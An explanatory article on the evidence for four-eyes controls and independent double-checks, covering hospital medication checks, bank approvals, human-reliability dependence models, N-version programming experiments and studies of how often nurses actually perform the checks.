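# Do four-eyes controls and independent double-checks catch errors?

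## What a four-eyes control is and what it assumes

A four-eyes control is a rule that an action takes effect only after a second person has checked or approved it. Hospitals use these rules for high-risk drugs. For example, one nurse prepares a dose of insulin, and a second verifies it before the patient receives it. Banks use them for loans and payments, and finance departments for purchases and bookkeeping. The name refers to two people's four eyes. "Two-person control" and "dual authorisation" mean much the same thing.

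A four-eyes control assumes that a second person will notice some of the first person's mistakes, so fewer get through. How much the second check adds has to be measured, because two people can miss the same error, and someone who knows a colleague will check again may check less carefully the first time.

The question also matters, for two reasons, to committees that make autonomy decisions, meaning decisions to let an AI system take a wider range of actions without a person approving each one. When such a committee approves a change, it removes a four-eyes control, the person who approved each action. The committee is also a four-eyes control itself, because one group proposes the change and a second group has to accept it.

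### The main forms

In an independent double-check, the second person works without knowing the first person's result. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives an example from chemotherapy. A pharmacist recalculates the dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the original order, and only afterwards compares the answer with the syringe.

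In a primed double-check, the second person hears or sees the first person's result before checking it. For example, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial, tells a colleague it is five units of insulin and asks for a check. The colleague now expects five units and is more likely to see five. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an expectation. ISMP warns against primed checks and against two people working through the check together. Both forms differ from what the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* calls a self-check, in which people confirm their own finished work before passing it on.

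Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) point out in *What are we doing when we double check?* that full independence is easier to achieve for some tasks than for others. A nurse can count the pills and write the number down before looking at a colleague's count. But a nurse who compares a label with a prescription has to read one of them first, which creates an expectation about the other. For comparisons, a hospital can only weaken this effect, for instance by having staff read the digits of an infusion rate from right to left. Pfeiffer and colleagues would replace the word "primed" with an exact description of each procedure, but it is still a handy label for a check that starts from somebody else's answer.

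In the maker and checker arrangement used in payment systems, one employee, the maker, enters a transaction, and the system holds it until another employee, the checker, releases it. The checker normally sees everything the maker entered, so most checks of this kind are primed by design. The checker may simply click to approve the payment or may carry out a small investigation. GIACC, an anti-corruption centre, advises requiring a manager who countersigns a payment to make reasonable enquiries about its purpose and look at the supporting documents.

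When a loan needs second approval, one person recommends it and another accepts or refuses it. *Four Eyes Principle*, an entry in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference for risk managers, treats credit approval as the classic case of the control. It also describes a stricter variant, dual control, which requires both people to be present at the same time for a sensitive operation.

Segregation of duties is broader than a four-eyes control. The Association of Corporate Treasurers defines it as the principle that no employee should be able both to commit and to conceal fraud or errors in the usual course of work. The University of Edinburgh's *Segregation of Duties*, a page of finance rules, lists starting a transaction, approving it, recording it and reconciling the balances among the tasks to keep apart. Treasurers sometimes use "four eyes" as a synonym, but if one person pays the invoices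 and another reconciles the bank statement a month later, the duties are separate even though nobody else checked the payments before they went out.

In committee approval, a group votes or seeks consensus on a decision. Its members usually read the same papers and hear one another's views before they decide, so a committee of five is far from equivalent to five independent checks.

### Where the practice came from

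Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces early accounts of double-checking in hospitals to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the principle of redundancy from engineering. Under that principle, a system with a duplicate part keeps working when one copy fails. Westbrook, a patient-safety researcher at Macquarie University who campaigns to end mandatory double-checking, adds that nobody tested in clinical settings whether the principle carried over to nurses. One reason to doubt it is that a nurse may take less care when a colleague is also checking, whereas a pump runs just as well with a backup beside it.

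In banking, the Basel Committee (1997), an international group of banking supervisors, made separation of functions part of an international standard. Under Principle 14 of its 25 core principles, supervisors should make sure that banks separate the functions of committing the bank, paying away its funds, and accounting for its assets and liabilities. The phrase "four eyes principles" appears in the committee's *Core Principles Methodology* (1999), a companion document for judging whether countries comply. There it covers segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures, which the committee drew from the 1997 principles and related papers. The version in force since April 2024, published by the Bank for International Settlements, lists the same four items under the same heading. The committee also wanted the people assessing compliance to work at least in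 pairs, with varied perspectives.

Here too, several organisations were recommending the four-eyes rule as a remedy against corruption before its effect had been measured. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found neither a theoretical analysis of the rule for this purpose nor any traceable empirical evidence that it worked.

### Three aims that people run together

Open Measure's dictionary entry *4-Eyes Principle* describes the control as reducing "inconsiderate, fraudulent or suboptimal decisions", which are three different problems.

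A slip happens when people know the right thing to do but accidentally do something else, such as picking up the wrong vial or typing an extra zero. A loan officer who shows poor judgement does what he meant to do, but lends to a firm that cannot repay. A fraudster also acts as intended, but knows that the action is wrong and wants it to pass the check.

To catch a slip, the second person mostly has to compare two pieces of information carefully. Correcting poor judgement takes what Pfeiffer and colleagues call a plausibility review, in which the second person uses professional knowledge to judge whether the order makes sense. A nurse who correctly matches a syringe to a prescription will still give the wrong dose if the doctor prescribed the wrong dose. People also seem to find it hard to switch between the two kinds of checking. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers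 added a question to a checklist to trigger critical thinking, and nurses became no better at spotting clinical decision errors. So evidence that double-checks catch wrong vials is only weak evidence that they catch wrongly prescribed doses, and even weaker evidence that they catch bad loans.

Independence may also matter differently. Pfeiffer and colleagues think it is unimportant for plausibility reviews, where quiet and freedom from interruption matter more. That may be right for a nurse reading a prescription, but it is less convincing for a credit approver who reads a colleague's enthusiastic recommendation before opening the accounts.

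Fraud differs from both because the person on the other side adapts, for example by waiting until the careful approver is on holiday. Much of the control's value against fraud is supposed to come before any check takes place, because a would-be fraudster now needs an accomplice, as the University of Edinburgh says in its rules. Studies of nurses checking syringes cannot show whether a second person makes dishonesty less likely, because that depends on how pairs behave under temptation. In Schikora's laboratory game, two officials who decided jointly, each with a veto, completed more corrupt deals than officials who decided alone. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the pair on the briber's side instead, and found no effect in a single round but smaller bribes when the game was repeated.

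The consequences of missing an error also vary. The Association of Corporate Treasurers notes that a corporate treasury can usually correct an error, though at a high price, but may never recover money lost to fraud. In a hospital, even an innocent slip can do irreversible harm. A modest detection rate could therefore be good enough in a treasury but far too low in a hospital.

### The argument and its five conditions

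Spelled out, the case for a second check runs like this. The first person lets some errors through. The second person examines the same work and finds a share of them. Fewer errors therefore take effect than if the first person had worked alone, and the reduction is large enough to be worth the time. For that conclusion to follow, five things have to hold:

1. The people involved do the check as the rule describes it.
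2. The second person judges independently of the first.
3. Neither person reduces effort because the other is there.
4. The second person has the information, the interest and the power to object.
5. The two neither collude nor share a misunderstanding.

A four-eyes control assumes that staff do the check as written, but the usual record of a check is a signature, which doesn't prove that anyone did so. ISMP reports that some staff see the double-check as a second signature or scan that lets the work continue. The extreme form of this is rubber-stamping, which means approving something without an examination that could have changed the decision.

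Independence matters because a second checker is useful only for catching errors the first one missed. If both people tend to miss the same errors, which is called dependence, the second check mostly finds what the first already found. Causes of dependence include priming and trust. ISMP lists excessive trust in the colleague among the common reasons checks fail, along with checking by habit and stopping once the first details look right.

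Two effects can reduce effort. In social loafing, people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task alone. In diffusion of responsibility, each person feels less answerable when others are answerable too. Either effect can influence the first person as much as the second, and if both people relax far enough, the pair will catch fewer errors than one careful person working alone.

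A four-eyes control also assumes that the second person has enough information and authority to challenge the first. An approver who sees only the proposer's summary can check little beyond whether it is consistent. A junior nurse may notice a wrong dose and say nothing because the colleague is senior. The BIS's current Basel text requires supervisors to establish that a bank's control staff have enough expertise and authority to be an effective check on the people who bring in business. A footnote adds that their pay should not depend on the business lines they oversee, since an approver whose bonus grows with lending has a reason to approve.

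The last condition differs from independence, because two people can work in separate rooms and still make the same mistake. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise inside one person's head, such as a miscalculation, from errors that the surroundings produce, such as misreading a badly designed label. A second person will rarely repeat the same miscalculation, but a label that misled the first nurse can also mislead the second, even if they work apart. Collusion is the deliberate version of the same problem, which is why GIACC suggests that, for payments with more than a low risk of corruption, the second signature should come from a different department.

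Each of these conditions can be met to a degree, and a control can still work when several are only partly met. Their importance also depends on what the control is for. A check for slips can work even if the second person has little authority, as long as that person looks carefully, but a check against fraud fails if the two people collude.

### How researchers measure whether it works

The most direct way to test a check is to plant errors and count how many the checkers find. The researchers know how many errors there were, so they can calculate an exact detection rate, the share of the errors present that the check finds. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), a randomised simulation trial by Westbrook's group, uses this method. However, nurses in a simulation may be more alert than nurses in the eighth hour of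 a shift, and they meet far more errors than they normally would on a ward.

Researchers can instead compare error rates in real work. Some send observers to the ward, which is thorough but expensive, while others count the errors that staff report, which is cheap but can mislead badly. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, describe an Australian hospital where staff reported five errors in seven months of double-checking and four in a similar period of single-checking. Counts this small suggest that many errors went unreported, and they are too small to compare. A better check may also raise the number of reported errors because it finds more of them.

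The usual measure of loan decisions is default, the failure of a borrower to repay. Defaults show which loans the bank should have refused (false approvals) but not which good loans it turned away (false rejections), because nobody observes whether a refused borrower would have repaid. An approver who refused every application would therefore have no defaults. Fraud is also hard to measure, since a fraud that the control deterred leaves no trace.

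Harm to patients is the outcome people care about most and the hardest to study, because serious harm is rare and detecting a change in it requires a great many patients. Pfeiffer and colleagues note that none of the 13 studies in a 2019 systematic review examined the link between double-checking and harm to patients. Westbrook describes a later study from an American children's intensive care unit that tracked deaths and length of stay after the unit dropped mandatory checks.

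Two statistical terms recur in this research, the first of which is the odds ratio. Suppose that nurses working alone find 60 of 100 planted errors and pairs find 75 of 100. The odds of detection are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for the single nurses and 75 to 25, or 3, for the pairs. The odds ratio is 3 divided by 1.5, which is 2. A value of 1 would mean no difference. The pairs in this example find a quarter more errors, not twice as many, even though the odds ratio is 2. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates only when the outcome is rare.

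The other term is the confidence interval, a range that allows for chance. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In a 1992 trial on Australian geriatric wards, reviewed by Alsulami and colleagues, the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse (interval 2.45 to 3.51) and 2.12 with two (1.69 to 2.55). The difference is 0.86, and a rough calculation puts its interval at 0.2 to 1.5. That interval excludes zero, which suggests a real difference even though the intervals for the two rates overlap slightly.

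An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the second nurse made no difference. In the invented example with 100 planted errors on each side, the interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.7, so the data fit anything from a slight benefit to a large one. With only 20 errors on each side and the same percentages, the odds ratio would still be 2, but the interval would run from 0.5 to 7.7, and nobody could tell whether the second nurse had helped or made things worse.

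## How much a second checker should add in theory

Suppose two checkers each miss a share q of the errors, and the second is just as likely to miss an error the first missed as any other. The second then misses a share q of what the first let through, so q² of the errors get past both. If each checker detects 70% of errors, q is 0.3, so 9% get past both and together they find 91%. A third checker, under the same assumptions, would cut the share missed by all three to 2.7% and raise the detection rate to 97.3%.

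If each checker independently finds 70% of errors, the second adds 21 percentage points and the third adds 6.3, because fewer errors are left to find. In general, the second adds q(1−q), where q is the share of errors each person finds. This gain is largest when each finds half the errors. Two people who each find 10% find 19% together. When each finds 95%, the second checker raises the total to 99.75%, which is a gain of less than five points but cuts the number of undetected errors by a factor of 20.

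Whether a second check is worth the time also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a ward makes one mistake in every 1,000 doses. Over 10,000 doses, a single checker with a 70% detection rate stops seven of the ten mistakes, and a second, independent checker stops about two of the remaining three. The ward therefore does 10,000 extra checks to stop about two more mistakes. That could easily be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose, but it is hard to justify for vitamin tablets.

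### When both people miss the same errors

The usual measure of dependence is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, written r. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both checkers miss exactly the same errors.

To see how r changes the result, give each checker a score of 1 for every error missed and 0 for every error found. The average score is q, and its variance, a measure of spread, is q(1−q). The covariance of the two sets of scores is the share of errors that both people miss, minus the q² that both would miss by chance. Correlation is covariance divided by variance, which rearranges to:

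share both miss = q² + r·q(1−q)

With q = 0.3 and r = 0, both checkers miss the same 9% of errors, as before. With r = 0.5, they both miss 19.5%, and the pair finds 80.5%. With r = 1, they both miss 30%, and the second checker finds nothing that the first missed. The second checker's contribution is always (1−r) times what it would be under independence, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it.

By the same formula, the second checker misses a share q + r(1−q) of the errors the first person missed. With q = 0.3 and r = 0.5, that is 65%. A hospital that tested the second checker alone would record a 70% detection rate, but the same person would catch only 35% of the errors the first person missed.

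Correlation can also be negative if the two people have different strengths. If a pharmacist is good at spotting wrong doses and a nurse at spotting wrong patients, the pair can catch more than 91% of errors. At q = 0.3, they would catch every error if r were about −0.43.

Dependence between checkers increases the share of errors both miss by a larger factor when the checkers are good. At q = 0.3, a correlation of r = 0.1 raises that share only from 9% to 11.1%. At q = 0.001, the same correlation raises it from one in a million to about one in 10,000. Multiplying two small error rates together therefore gives a reliable estimate only if r is extremely close to zero.

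All of this assumes that q stays fixed. If people check less carefully because a colleague is also checking, q rises, which is a separate reason a pair may catch fewer errors than expected.

### The five levels in the THERP handbook

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have to quantify dependence to estimate how often one human failure will follow another. Many use THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, based on factors such as how close the two tasks are in space and time. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second task fails if the first has failed. In these formulas, k is the chance that the second task would fail if it were independent of the first.

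Applied to two checkers who would each miss 10% of errors when working independently, the levels give these results:

| Level of dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | Result for k = 10% | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

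The pair's detection rate therefore runs from 99% at zero dependence to 90% at complete dependence. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) point out that all five formulas have the form k + a(1−k), with a set at 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. This is the expression given above for the second checker's misses, with a in place of r, so when the two checkers are equally good, choosing a THERP level means guessing the correlation between their misses.

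The evidence behind the levels is very thin. Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for the percentages. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Swain and Guttmann chose values that gave believable answers for the error rates typical of nuclear plants. They had earlier tried a scheme in which low dependence meant 25% instead of 5%, but dropped it because the results were too far from independence. For the checkers in the table, that scheme would have put the low-dependence figure at 32.5% instead of 14.5%.

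Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the percentages from data. Student operators ran a start-up on a simulated nuclear plant, and the researchers counted how often someone who failed one step also failed a later one. For eight pairs of steps, the estimates ran from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. But each estimate is based on 12 to 16 students, of whom only one or two failed both steps. In one pair, only one of 16 students failed the first step, and that student also failed the second, so the estimate was 100%. If that student had got the second step right, it would have been 0%. The same person also carried out both steps, so the data don't directly measure how often a second person repeats a colleague's miss.

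The table is still useful for seeing how much the answer changes with the assumed dependence between the checkers, but a hospital or bank can't use it to work out which row applies to its own checks.

### Separately written programs that failed together

A much larger test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. By the 1980s, engineers were using a two-program variant to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. The promised gain in reliability rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

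*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The researchers had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student's program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared every output with that of a reference program.

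Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

Keeping the programmers apart did not prevent joint failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, although chance alone would have produced less than one joint failure. Many other pairs of programs never failed together.

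About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but sometimes gives the wrong answer on a computer with limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same mistake. They also suggested that testing may remove the faults unique to one program and leave the shared ones. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

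Eckhardt and Lee showed in a 1985 mathematical model that differences in difficulty are enough to make people who never communicate tend to miss the same errors. If half of all errors are easy, so that each checker misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 50%, then each checker misses 30% overall. Both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, which averages to 13%, compared with the 9% that the simple formula predicts. The correlation between their misses is about 0.19. An independent double-check removes the influence of one checker on the other, but hard errors remain hard to see, so it will usually catch fewer errors than the formula predicts.

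Knight and Leveson tested one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees. Inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the shared faults, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also produced several of them. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it.

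Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tested 48 programs in three programming languages, written by agents using models from a range of companies. Programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake: they calculated the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Changing the language or the agent did not eliminate the shared failures.

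Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took every group of three programs and let the majority decide, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting gives very little protection against a mistake that most of the programs share.

Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two programs were both wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. But two nurses who calculate a dose separately and compare results will notice an error unless they both get the same wrong number, so the share of calculations both get wrong overstates how many errors they miss. A nurse who only looks over a colleague's finished work has no second answer to compare, so may miss errors that separate calculations would reveal.

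### What a second approval costs

So far we have considered only missed errors, but a checker can also raise a false alarm. On a ward, this usually delays the nurses by a few minutes while they check again. When an approver wrongly refuses a loan or an investment, the organisation loses the deal.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985) built a model around these two mistakes in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two people in a row accept it. In a polyarchy, a project that the first person rejects goes to a second person, and one acceptance is enough. A four-eyes control is a hierarchy in this sense, and the proposer often acts as the first screen.

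Suppose each approver accepts 30% of bad proposals and 90% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, they accept 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the bad proposals and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the good ones. The second approval cuts the false approval rate by 21 percentage points and raises the false rejection rate by nine.

Whether a second approver helps depends on how many proposals are bad and how much each bad one loses. Suppose 200 of 1,000 proposals are bad, and that a good one earns 1 and a bad one loses 1. A single approver accepts 720 good and 60 bad proposals, for a net gain of 660. Two approvers accept 648 good and 18 bad, for a net gain of 630, so the organisation is worse off even before it pays the second approver. If each bad proposal loses 10 instead, the net gain is 120 with one approver and 468 with two.

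The general condition follows directly. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, L the loss from accepting a bad one and G the gain from accepting a good one. Leaving aside the cost of the review, the second approval pays if:

0.21 × b × L > 0.09 × (1 − b) × G

If a bad proposal costs as much as a good one earns (L = G), a second checker is worth adding only when more than 30% of proposals are bad. If a bad proposal costs ten times what a good one earns, the threshold falls to about 4%. Lending is often like this, because a bank earns a modest margin on a good loan and can lose most of the principal on a bad one. If a good proposal earns ten times what a bad one costs, the threshold rises to about 81%. A research funder looking for rare breakthroughs may be in that position and should hesitate before requiring another approval.

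Sah and Stiglitz compare the hierarchy with the polyarchy rather than with a single approver, and they focus on the proposals that split the two reviewers. A hierarchy rejects all of these and a polyarchy accepts them, so the better arrangement depends on whether split proposals are profitable on average. With the numbers above, the reviewers split on 42% of bad proposals and 18% of good ones. A single approver accepts exactly half of the split proposals, so the threshold for preferring a hierarchy to a polyarchy is the same as for preferring two approvals to one.

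Further approvers are harder to justify. In the same example, a third approval stops another 6.3% of bad proposals but loses another 8.1% of good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the third approval is worthwhile only if more than 56% of the original proposals were bad. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz later worked out the best number of people for each arrangement, taking into account the cost of evaluations and both kinds of mistake.

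When the two approvers' verdicts are correlated, the second approval stops fewer bad proposals but also loses fewer good ones. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 among bad proposals and among good ones, perhaps because the approvers read the same papers. Together they then accept 19.5% of the bad proposals and 85.5% of the good ones. The second approval now stops 10.5% of bad proposals instead of 21%, and loses 4.5% of good ones instead of 9%. The break-even share of bad proposals stays at 30%, but the net gain is half as large and the second approver costs the same.

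Approvers may also change their standards when they know about each other. In the Sah and Stiglitz model, people in a hierarchy do best by being more lenient than people in a polyarchy, because another person will also have to say yes. Suppose each approver relaxes enough to accept 95% of good proposals and 44% of bad ones. Two in a row then accept 90% of the good and 19% of the bad, which is about as many good proposals as the original single approver accepted and about a third fewer bad ones.

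Letting reviewers adjust their standards can reverse which arrangement does better. With fixed standards, a larger share of bad proposals favours the hierarchy. But in an example where Sah and Stiglitz let everyone choose the best standard, with equal gains and losses, the polyarchy did better when most proposals were bad. Its members became strict enough to reject most of the bad proposals, and a second review let through good ones that the first reviewer had turned down. An organisation with many bad proposals might do better to raise the standard for a single approval, and allow an appeal, than to require a second signature.

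## Whether double-checks are done as written on hospital wards

Calculations of what a second checker adds hold only if the check is done. The most detailed study of whether nurses do it took place at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney, where Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children in 2016. The hospital required an independent double-check for most medicines. Under its written policy, the two nurses were not to share details of the medicine before or during the check. The policy included a flow chart of what each nurse should do.

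Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications followed nurses on nine wards between 7 am and 10 pm, on weekdays and weekends, and recorded each dose on a handheld device as the nurse gave it. They counted a check as independent only if the nurses worked separately at every step an observer could see. They counted it as primed if one nurse gave the other information at any step, for example by naming the drug.

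Of the 3,563 doses that needed an independent double-check, 36 (1.0%) got one, 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed check, and 231 (6.5%) got an incomplete check or none. A second nurse nearly always took part, but almost never in the way the hospital had asked for. Nurses may also have followed the policy more closely because someone was watching. However, the definition of an independent check was strict. A check counted as primed whether the nurses worked separately except for one spoken drug name or read everything aloud together, and the team could not tell from its data whether the amount of priming mattered.

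Most other research can't show whether Sydney is typical. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies, in which adherence ranged from 52% to 97% of doses. But only three of the studies distinguished independent from primed checks, so most figures measure only how often a second nurse took part. In one of the more detailed studies, researchers at a British children's hospital observed 2,000 doses and up to 15 steps for each. Nurses double-checked 11 of the steps at least 90% of the time but the dose calculation only 30% of the time, although a calculation is one of the easiest things to check independently.

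In *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026) asked medication safety officers at English hospital trusts how often double-checking followed policy. Of the 48 who replied, two (4%) said "always", 29% said "most of the time" and a third said "some of the time". One officer suspected that nurses often ask a colleague to check "this morphine" when they should ask what the drug is.

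### Why nurses skip the check or do it together

Many nurses may not know what the rule requires. Halligan and colleagues also read the policies of 82 trusts and found that 63% of the trusts asked for an independent check, but only 26% explained how to do one or why it mattered. In *Nurses' knowledge about the double-checking process for medicines administration*, a survey at a UK children's hospital, only 30 of 48 nurses had seen the written policy. Of the 35 who defined double-checking, one gave a definition that matched the policy. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which three-quarters of practitioners preferred to do the check together.

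But the Sydney hospital had explained the procedure in detail and still got only 36 independent checks, so better instructions are unlikely to be enough. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found mostly practical obstacles, such as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Among the 48 nurses in the UK survey, 85% named interruptions as a barrier and 65% said they couldn't always find a colleague. In an Australian study, newly qualified nurses got a second check for 97% of the relevant doses in the medication room, where colleagues were already present, but for only 80% at the bedside.

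These obstacles explain skipped checks better than primed ones. Priming probably happens because a nurse who calls a colleague away from another patient will naturally say what the check is for, and because the colleague can get back sooner by looking at a finished syringe than by redoing the calculation.

Nurses also decide which checks are worth doing. In interviews, Dutch nurses said they were less likely to ask for a check when they knew the drug well, and more likely to ask when the calculation was hard or the patient's condition was complicated. This is a sensible way to ration time, but it won't catch a mistake that a confident nurse doesn't suspect. Some junior nurses avoided asking senior ones because they feared annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. In *Double checking medicines*, an interview study, 34 participants described deference to authority, a weaker sense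 of responsibility, automatic checking and lack of time.

In *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals, and 92% thought the added safety of double-checking justified the resources. Yet 28% said double-checking was often a superficial routine, and 45% said both people sometimes make the same mistake. While 15% said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, 30% said their colleagues did.

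The Swiss nurses also disagreed about what the check was for. Asked about its primary purpose, 61% agreed that it was to prevent errors in preparing the medicine and 51% that it was to detect prescribing errors. Some must have agreed with both, although the two aims call for different kinds of checking. Almost all (95%) found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. That reassurance may matter to people who handle chemotherapy every day, but a check can reassure both nurses without catching any errors.

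Zhao and colleagues found four attempts to improve adherence, with mixed results. A neonatal unit in Malaysia retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure, but covert observers found that second checks of drug calculations fell from 79.3% to 4.7%. The researchers blamed the difficulty of finding a second nurse and a reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues. At an American rehabilitation facility, documented double-checks of insulin rose from 35% to 72% after staff began putting co-signed stickers on patients' charts. A Chinese hospital reported 100% adherence based on inspections and nursing records. The American and Chinese results could reflect more signatures rather than more checking, especially since the one unit with covert observers had the worst result.

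The most convincing success came from an anaesthesia service for scans at an American children's hospital. Over 24 rounds of small changes, staff raised two-person checks of infusion pump settings from 0% to 90% of cases, and they caught four programming errors before the drug reached the patient. They built the check into a pause the team already took before each procedure, so nobody had to go looking for a second person. However, the staff reported these figures themselves.

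### Whether the checks nurses actually do prevent errors

A primed check might still be better than none. To find out, the Sydney team had a reviewer compare the observers' records with the patients' charts. The reviewer didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked, and counted as an error any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. This method measures the errors that remain after a check, so it can't give a detection rate.

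When the hospital required a double-check, the error rate was 72 per 100 doses that were double-checked and 71 per 100 that were not. After adjustment for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio for an error was 0.89 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). The result for the potential severity of errors was similar, at 0.86 (0.65 to 1.15). The team therefore found no clear benefit from primed checks, but the interval for errors includes effects ranging from a cut of about a third in the odds to a rise of about a fifth.

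The study can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses rarely did them. The team had to pool the 36 independent checks with the primed ones because analysing so few separately would have revealed very little. If about 70% of doses contain an error, the rate in a sample of 36 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 percentage points. The direct tests of independent checks have come from simulations.

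For 1,577 doses, nurses could decide whether to ask for a check, and they did so for 416. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of these checks were independent, so less priming can't explain why they seemed to work better than mandatory ones.

One explanation is that nurses ask for help when they are unsure, and both people then pay attention. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. If nurses asked mainly about doses that were likely to go wrong, the odds ratio would underestimate the benefit.

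But calm conditions could also lead to both more checks and fewer errors, since nurses chose to double-check more often after 6 pm and when they were not multitasking. The team adjusted for these two factors but could not measure everything that makes a nurse careful on a particular day.

The medicines also differed. Nurses could choose whether to double-check lower-risk products such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, and the benefit there was a fall in dose errors from 29.0 to 17.3 per 100 doses. A second nurse can spot a wrong dose fairly easily. Where checks were compulsory, an error rate above 70 per 100 suggests that many of the errors were departures from procedure that the whole ward had come to see as normal. A second nurse with the same habits would not object to them, however carefully the pair checked.

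The comparison for mandated checks may also understate the benefit of double-checking. Its "unchecked" group was the 231 doses for which nurses had broken the rule, and some of those had been partly checked. If nurses skipped the check mostly when they felt sure of the dose, as the Dutch nurses described, the unchecked doses were already safer than average.

Finally, the gap between the two results could be due to chance. The odds ratio for mandated checks was about 1.25 times that for the checks nurses chose to do, but a rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.8 to 1.9. The Sydney data are therefore consistent with the idea that nurses' judgement is a better trigger for a check than a rule, but they are far from proving it.

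### Earlier comparisons of one nurse with two

The best evidence in favour of a second nurse is still the 1992 trial on Australian geriatric wards, in which the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. Alsulami and colleagues report that one ward switched from two nurses to one after 23 weeks, a second did the reverse, and a third used two nurses throughout. At face value, the second nurse prevented one error in about every 1,160 doses. Using a single nurse would have saved 17.1 hours per 1,000 doses, so preventing each error took about 20 extra hours of nursing time.

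The trial was large, with 129,234 doses, but Koyama and colleagues point to several weaknesses. Errors became less common on all three wards during the study, perhaps because staff knew about it. The researchers also relied on charts and, for some types of error, on voluntary incident reports. The Sydney observers, who used a broad definition of error, recorded well over 100 times as many errors per dose, so the geriatric trial may have missed most errors.

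In a trial of insulin injections at an American hospital, researchers randomly assigned five units to double-checking or the usual single check. Across 5,238 injections, the odds ratio for an error was 0.72 (0.64 to 0.81) in favour of double-checking. But injections by the same nurse tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number by different nurses. Once the researchers allowed for this, the odds ratio was 0.85 (0.59 to 1.21), which could be due to chance. A worse problem is that they counted errors through anonymous self-reports in the double-check group and chart review in the single-check group. Nurses can't report errors they haven't noticed, so double-checking would probably have looked better even if it had no effect.

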